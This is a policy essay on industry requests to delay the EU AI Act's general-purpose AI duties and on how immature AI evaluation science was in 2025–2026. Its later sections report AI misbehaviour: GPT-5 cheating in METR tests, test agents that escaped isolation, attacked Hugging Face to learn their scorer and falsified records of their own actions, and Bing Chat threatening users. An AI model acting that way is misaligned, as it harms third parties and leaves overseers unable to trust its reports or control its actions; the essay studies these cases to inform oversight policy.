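All seven requests for delay cited the economy, an argument well suited to Brussels in 2025. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in a widely read report that the EU was falling behind, and the Commission had promised simpler rules. In one of the letters released to The Irish Times, Nick Clegg, then Meta's top lobbyist, told Virkkunen of a "growing disconnect" between European leaders' hopes for AI and their regulators' slow approach. He blamed regulatory delays for Europeans getting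 AI technology later than others. Reuters reported that CCIA's Daniel Friedlaender warned that without a pause the EU would "risk stalling innovation altogether".

Meta offered some evidence in October, writing that only 20% of founders expected the Act to have a positive effect and that more than 70 listed companies had named the Act as a business risk in filings to the US financial regulator. Neither figure is strong evidence of economic harm, because listed companies routinely warn investors about new laws and the founders were giving expectations rather than reporting results. Meta had a stronger argument when it complained that the Commission had never assessed the cost of the GPAI rules. Legislators added them after the Commission had finished its impact assessment, so nobody had compared their expected benefits and costs in the usual way.

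*KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a 2026 policy paper by Christopher von Eynern and Schnock, disputes the premise. It argues that research has not clearly shown that regulation reduces innovation, and that rules can encourage innovation as well as hinder it. It also argues that the omnibus changes mainly benefit dominant US companies and so would do little for European competitiveness. The paper is openly critical of the industry, and its point about US companies applies less well to the manufacturers and banks that signed the July letter. But it is right that a rule can raise one company's costs without necessarily harming Europe.

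A company can also use this argument to ask for a shorter Code, a later date or no law at all, and the argument still applies after the Commission publishes a document. This may be why Meta relied on it in March 2026, eight months after the Code came out.

### DIGITALEUROPE's request for a delay

DIGITALEUROPE made the most specific case for waiting for documents. It proposed that each high-risk requirement automatically apply twelve months after the relevant harmonised standard was published. It expected the first standards no earlier than mid-2026 and the full set no earlier than December 2026. It also noted that the EU had already postponed its medical devices law because of similar problems.

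If the last standards came out in December 2026, their requirements would apply under this rule from December 2027, the same month the omnibus starts the duties for listed uses. For any later standard, the rule would give companies more time than the omnibus does.

For GPAI models, DIGITALEUROPE asked for a permanent exemption rather than a pause. Models already on the market would have been exempt from most of the duties unless their providers changed them so much that they became distinct models. Only the copyright policy and the summary of training data would still have been due in August 2027. The Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk released in June 2025 to assess those risks by August 2027, but under the proposal it might never have had to. DIGITALEUROPE argued that companies might withdraw older models rather than pay to make them comply, which would harm customers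 who had built products on them. That is a fair concern for harmless models, but the exemption would also have covered dangerous ones. Legislators did not include the exemption in the omnibus.

### Meta's case against the whole GPAI chapter

Meta's demands grew unevenly during 2025. In a confidential paper early in the year, it called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. By May it was asking for a pause. In July it refused to sign the Code, and Joel Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

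On 5 September, a month after the GPAI duties began, Meta made a narrower request. Facebook Germany's register entry, *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025), lists a paper asking the Commission to revise the Code, the GPAI guidelines and the templates, and make them consistent. Less than six weeks later, Meta told the Commission that guidance could not fix the GPAI rules because their faults were structural, and that it wanted Chapter V deleted. In October Meta therefore ruled out the kind of remedy it had requested in September, though the two requests may have been a first choice and a fallback.

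Meta's October submission is the clear exception to the pattern in the requests for delay. Meta wrote that the GPAI duties were "infeasible given the current state of AI science and engineering". It pointed out that the standardised protocols the Act requires for evaluations did not exist, which is a complaint about missing documents. But it also wrote that researchers had not agreed on metrics or thresholds for advanced models, and that quantifying risks in advance was "highly speculative" because behaviour emerges unexpectedly and varies with context. These further objections concern the state of the science, so the Commission could not have met them by publishing documents.

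Meta also attacked the compute threshold. It argued that there was no common method for counting operations across different hardware, and that newer models could reason about as well as the leading ones after much cheaper training. It added that a large model built only for translation might be fairly harmless, while a small one trained for influence operations could do serious damage.

Meta asked for the pause so that legislators could remove the GPAI chapter, not to wait for the science to improve. Its main objection, that the EU should regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves, would apply even if every test were perfect. Meta also wrote that the systemic risks behind the GPAI rules had "not materialised". This does not quite contradict its claim that nobody can measure them, because harm that has already happened is easier to see than a dangerous capability. But if Meta considers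 the measurements speculative, it has little basis for confidence that the harm won't occur later.

By March 2026 Meta still wanted the pause, but its two-page paper for the German digital ministry no longer made the science argument or asked for the chapter to be deleted.

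## How immature the science was, and whether that was a reason to wait

Microsoft and Meta were largely right that evaluation science was immature in 2025. Testers could often show that a model had a dangerous skill, but had much weaker grounds for concluding that it lacked one. Studies in 2026 clarified several risks, while new models became too capable for many of the tests. Weak science alone does not justify a delay. Waiting makes sense if researchers will learn what they need without the rule, if an early rule would tie companies to bad methods, and if models can do little harm in the meantime.

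### What evaluators could establish in 2025

Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, also led the about 100 experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The report described existing evaluations as mostly "spot checks" of how a model behaves in particular situations. Such checks can miss hazards and can overstate or understate a model's abilities, because people use models in conditions that testers did not reproduce.

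A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks designed to show whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected a model's general ability. A company could therefore have raised its safety score just by training a more capable model, which might also be more dangerous.

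Evaluators had still learned a lot. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI found that models did better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work. They completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. In 2025 they began to complete hacking tasks that typically require ten years' experience.

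In tests like these, success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a test network has shown it can break into at least that network, but a model with the same skill may fail because it lacked a tool, received poor instructions or refused the task. Immature methods therefore weaken reassuring results more than alarming ones, and a company that wants to release a model needs reassuring results.

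METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

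METR needed the model's reasoning and information from OpenAI to reach this conclusion, because the model's answers to prompts would not have been enough. Since METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it, Microsoft had a point when it wrote that nobody had settled how to validate an outside test.

Microsoft was also right that outside evaluators were scarce, and some kinds of evidence barely existed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found only a few earlier studies of whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work, and those were short or had ten participants or fewer.

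### A biology trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger study in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many finished the three core tasks.

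| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant. But only nine people finished, so a few more successes in either group would have changed the comparison. Language models could have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplied it by 2.6, and either would be compatible with the result. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps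 the researchers tracked. Overall, these models probably gave beginners modest help at most.

AISI had found that models wrote protocols better than experts did, yet very few beginners with a model could do the whole job. A regulator who looked only at written tests would probably have overestimated the danger from beginners in mid-2025. This is good evidence that evaluations were not yet valid measures of risk.

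The trial doesn't show that weapons were the wrong risk to put on the Code's mandatory list. A model may help trained biologists more than it helps students. Companies had also released newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026, and the results may not apply to those models.

### Rising capabilities and short-lived tests

One common measure of progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long skilled people take to do the task. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025. The paper estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

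Several analysts have questioned how exact such figures are. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated them for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. Large systematic errors could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a broader criticism, calculating that extrapolations from METR's chart imply horizons 33 times as long as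 OpenAI's own figures for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's.

Evaluators therefore know how fast models are improving on these tests better than they know what a given model can do at work. If the law imposed extra duties on models with a horizon of ten hours, an error of that size could mean that a model measured at ten hours had a true horizon anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours. A duty to repeat the tests on each new model would depend much less on the exact figure.

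Good tests also cost more as models improve. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that its revised set of tasks had "relatively few" that the latest models could not do. Adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost at more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

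Tasks that require judgement are even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI could not yet relieve the shortage of good tests by writing them.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models soon exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

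AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

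AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error affected the test, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. But they leave little doubt that the models have the skill. The test also can't distinguish these models from stronger ones, so an evaluation that gives a clear answer about one model can be of little use for the next.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

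In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when many of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

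The agents had recognised that they were in a test and identified which one. They used the published paper about it to work out how they would be scored, although they got part of this wrong. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

Evaluators usually assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere, and that the record shows what it did. This incident weakens both assumptions. Evaluators can no longer take for granted that a model will treat a test as ordinary work, though the incident doesn't show that models behave well in tests and badly in real use, since these agents misbehaved during a test. Reliable records matter more when an evaluation relies on reading the model's reasoning, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5 did a year earlier, than when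 it is a simple quiz.

In the incident, hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack that nobody had asked for, and some of them recognised that it was outside their task. It was not a lasting loss of control, because the activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Critics who argued in late 2024 that loss of control was too speculative for the Code's list could fairly point to a lack of real cases. Now that there is a documented one, a duty to look for such behaviour is harder to dismiss as guesswork.

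### The argument over evidence-based policy

The dispute over when to regulate an uncertain risk extends well beyond the EU. Casper and colleagues collect statements from Americans who wanted stronger evidence first. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 partly because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of other computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to acting on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because there are no past data to check them against.

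Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more moderate position in a 2024 article. They argued that "highly committal" policies should address only risks supported by strong evidence, and they also called for evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. In 2025, Bommasani and nineteen others developed the approach in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. They argued that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence.

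The case for waiting is strongest where a bad rule could do more harm than no rule. A weak test can give false reassurance, and a company that has passed an official one may not test any further. A required test also takes up the time of the few people who could be developing a better one. Companies then hire staff and build software for the old test, which gives them a reason to defend it when researchers want to replace it. An overly strict rule can also do harm. If the EU had restricted models in mid-2025 because they did well on biology benchmarks, it might have held back useful medical research in order to keep beginners from getting help that Hong and colleagues could barely detect.

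Casper and colleagues reply that evidence accumulates unevenly. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A record without accidents can mislead them too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If legislators wait for proof, they may neglect the risks that companies have least reason to study. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to make it easier to find and study risks, and list 15 goals for such rules.

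They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the arguments that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. They set Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and the wording is very similar. They criticise five of Bommasani's 2024 co-authors for not disclosing ties to companies. These points are reasons to check an argument carefully, but they can't show that it is wrong. Tobacco companies were wrong because the evidence against smoking was already good, and whether the evidence on AI was good enough in 2025 is a separate question.

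The two groups of researchers disagree less than they seem to. Both want more testing and reporting, and Bommasani and his co-authors apply their strict standard only to highly committal policies. Under most of the Code's safety chapter, a company tests its model, records the results and tells the AI Office, which is not very committal. One part goes further, because a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable cannot simply release the model anyway, but the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. A critic who wants strong evidence before governments restrict models could consistently accept most of the Code.

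### Knowledge that companies can withhold

Researchers learned a great deal in 2026 without help from the Code. AISI works for the British government, Hong and colleagues designed their own trial, and OpenAI invited METR to investigate the July attack. Supporters of delay could argue that the science was advancing well enough without the GPAI duties.

However, the investigators of the July attack depended on OpenAI for access. They spent six days on its premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit but invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. METR praised OpenAI's openness, though the agreement let the company remove non-public information from the published text. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about wording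 and redaction.

Anthropic gave METR deep access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That may well be a good reason, since publishing a rival's methods could speed up a race between companies. But outside readers can check only part of METR's reasoning.

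A legal duty can help here, because a company can show the AI Office confidential evidence that it would not publish. The regulator would then know more than the public and could compare companies. Confidential disclosure would not automatically improve the science, since researchers cannot build on results they never see. The Code's duty to let independent evaluators test released models and publish their findings is better suited to advancing the science.

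The Code may also produce knowledge that no company would produce alone. At the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, participants discussed a proposal that providers estimate when their future models will exceed the highest level of risk reached by their existing ones. Digital Watch reports that the Commission was also considering combining forecasts from across the industry to show trends in computing capacity, efficiency and data. A company has little reason to share such forecasts with its competitors, but it can give them to a regulator.

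Forecasts of this kind will often be wrong. AISI almost halved its estimate of the doubling time for hacking skills within three months. But if companies update their forecasts often, the AI Office can use them to work out which tests it is likely to need next. Without forecasts, it would learn that a test is too easy only when a new model passes it, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

### How easily the Code can change

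Article 56 of the Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes of practice, especially as standards emerge. The safety and security chapter can also adapt without a formal revision. Signatories define their own levels of dangerous capability and must reassess their risk management framework at least once a year. The chairs wrote that a provider's alternative method deserves consideration for wider use if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. They had also dropped the second draft's numerical targets.

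So the Code holds companies to few specific tests, and for most of what it requires, there is little reason to fear that it will lock in bad methods.

There are exceptions, however, such as the exemption from outside evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models, which depends partly on benchmark scores. If the new model and the older one both get nearly every question right, their scores will be almost equal even if the new model is much more capable. For example, two very different models of 2026 could look the same on the kind of hacking test that the older models AISI tested in 2025 could not complete. The Code requires a margin for measurement error, but a margin doesn't help when the test has no questions hard enough to separate the models. The AI Office should insist that the provider use a harder benchmark.

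The Code also treats 20 business days as enough time for most outside evaluations. Evaluators can run an existing test in that time, but AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. If evaluators have no suitable test ready when a company requests an evaluation, they may have to use an outdated one. A revision could allow more time to evaluate new kinds of risk, or the Commission could pay for tests before companies need them.

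The Commission has the power to revise the Act's compute threshold but had still not done so by July 2026. If Meta was right that much cheaper training could now produce comparable models, the threshold is outdated. Waiting for a better measure would have avoided that problem but left the EU with no threshold at all, and no better measure was ready. METR's time horizons would be a poor replacement because the figure for a single model can change a lot depending on how it is calculated.

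### What could happen during a two-year delay

The executives' letter of July 2025 asked for a two-year delay. METR's published doubling times give a rough idea of how much models could change in that time. The growth factor over two years is 2^(730/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Estimate of doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days, over the whole period in *Time Horizon 1.1* | 3.7 | About 13 times |
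| 131 days, since 2023 in *Time Horizon 1.1* | 5.6 | About 48 times |
| 3.6 months, from Kinniment and colleagues | 6.7 | About 100 times |

These figures extrapolate a trend and are not a forecast of harm. Fithian's result also means that a 48-fold increase does not make a model 48 times as capable. But even the slowest estimate implies that the models on sale at the end of the pause would have been very different from those at the start.

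A delay does only as much harm as the duties would have prevented, which is hard to estimate. Several large developers already tested their models under their own safety frameworks. The GPAI duties had applied for almost a year when the attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, and they did not prevent it. But the Commission could not fine anyone until the following month, and it is impossible to know whether the threat of a fine would have led OpenAI to isolate its agents better.

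The danger of waiting also differs between risks. Judging by Hong and colleagues' evidence, a delay in mid-2025 would probably have made little difference to how much language models helped beginners in biology. In cybersecurity, however, between April and December 2026 models went from succeeding in three of ten attempts against a weak network to complete success against a strong one. A pause until August 2027 would have covered that whole period. Nobody could have known this in July 2025, but evaluators already knew that capabilities were rising fast, and the executives asked for the same two-year delay for every risk.

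The *International AI Safety Report* described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless measures, while those that wait may be unprepared when a risk becomes real. The better course depends partly on how easily governments can correct each mistake. The AI Office can fairly easily ask for a different test next year, but it cannot go back and obtain information it needed before a dangerous model came out. If the company has published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it.

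### Optional methods, revisable methods and postponed duties

An immature method can justify changing a rule in several ways, and they have very different effects on a company with a dangerous model.

| Change to the rule | What the company must still do | When weak science supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a method optional | Evaluate the model, by a method it chooses | Several methods are about equally good, and the company gains nothing by choosing the weakest |
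| Make a method revisable | Use the best method available now, and a better one later | One method is clearly better at present but will soon be out of date |
| Postpone the duty | Nothing until the new date | No available method gives useful information, and a better one is likely by that date |

Making a method optional makes sense for technical choices such as which languages to test in, since a provider that supports only a few languages may know better than the AI Office which ones matter. It makes less sense for outside evaluation, because a provider that expects a bad result has a reason to decline the test. The providers with the most worrying models would then be the most likely to skip it.

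Revision can address most of the weaknesses that became visible in 2026. Evaluators replaced easy tests with harder ones, corrected their estimates and learned to check whether models were cheating. They could do this because they kept testing. The saturated benchmarks in the Code's exception for similarly safe models also need to be revised.

Meta argued in October 2025 that the GPAI duties were infeasible given the state of the science. That would justify a pause in testing only if the tests of the time were nearly worthless and there was some reason to expect good methods by August 2027 or August 2028, the dates that companies proposed. But the tests were already useful. METR had caught GPT-5 cheating, and AISI had measured a large rise in hacking skills. The work of 2026 also gives reason to doubt that good methods would arrive by the proposed dates. Evaluators improved their methods,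 but models improved faster, and METR's researchers concluded that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Postponing the duties until the science matured might therefore mean postponing them indefinitely.

A narrower postponement could still be reasonable. If the Code had required companies to state the exact probability that humans would lose control of a model, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would fully apply, because there are no past cases to calculate it from. The EU could have postponed that requirement and kept the rest. The chairs avoided the problem in the final Code by letting signatories describe the likelihood of harm in words where they cannot give a number.
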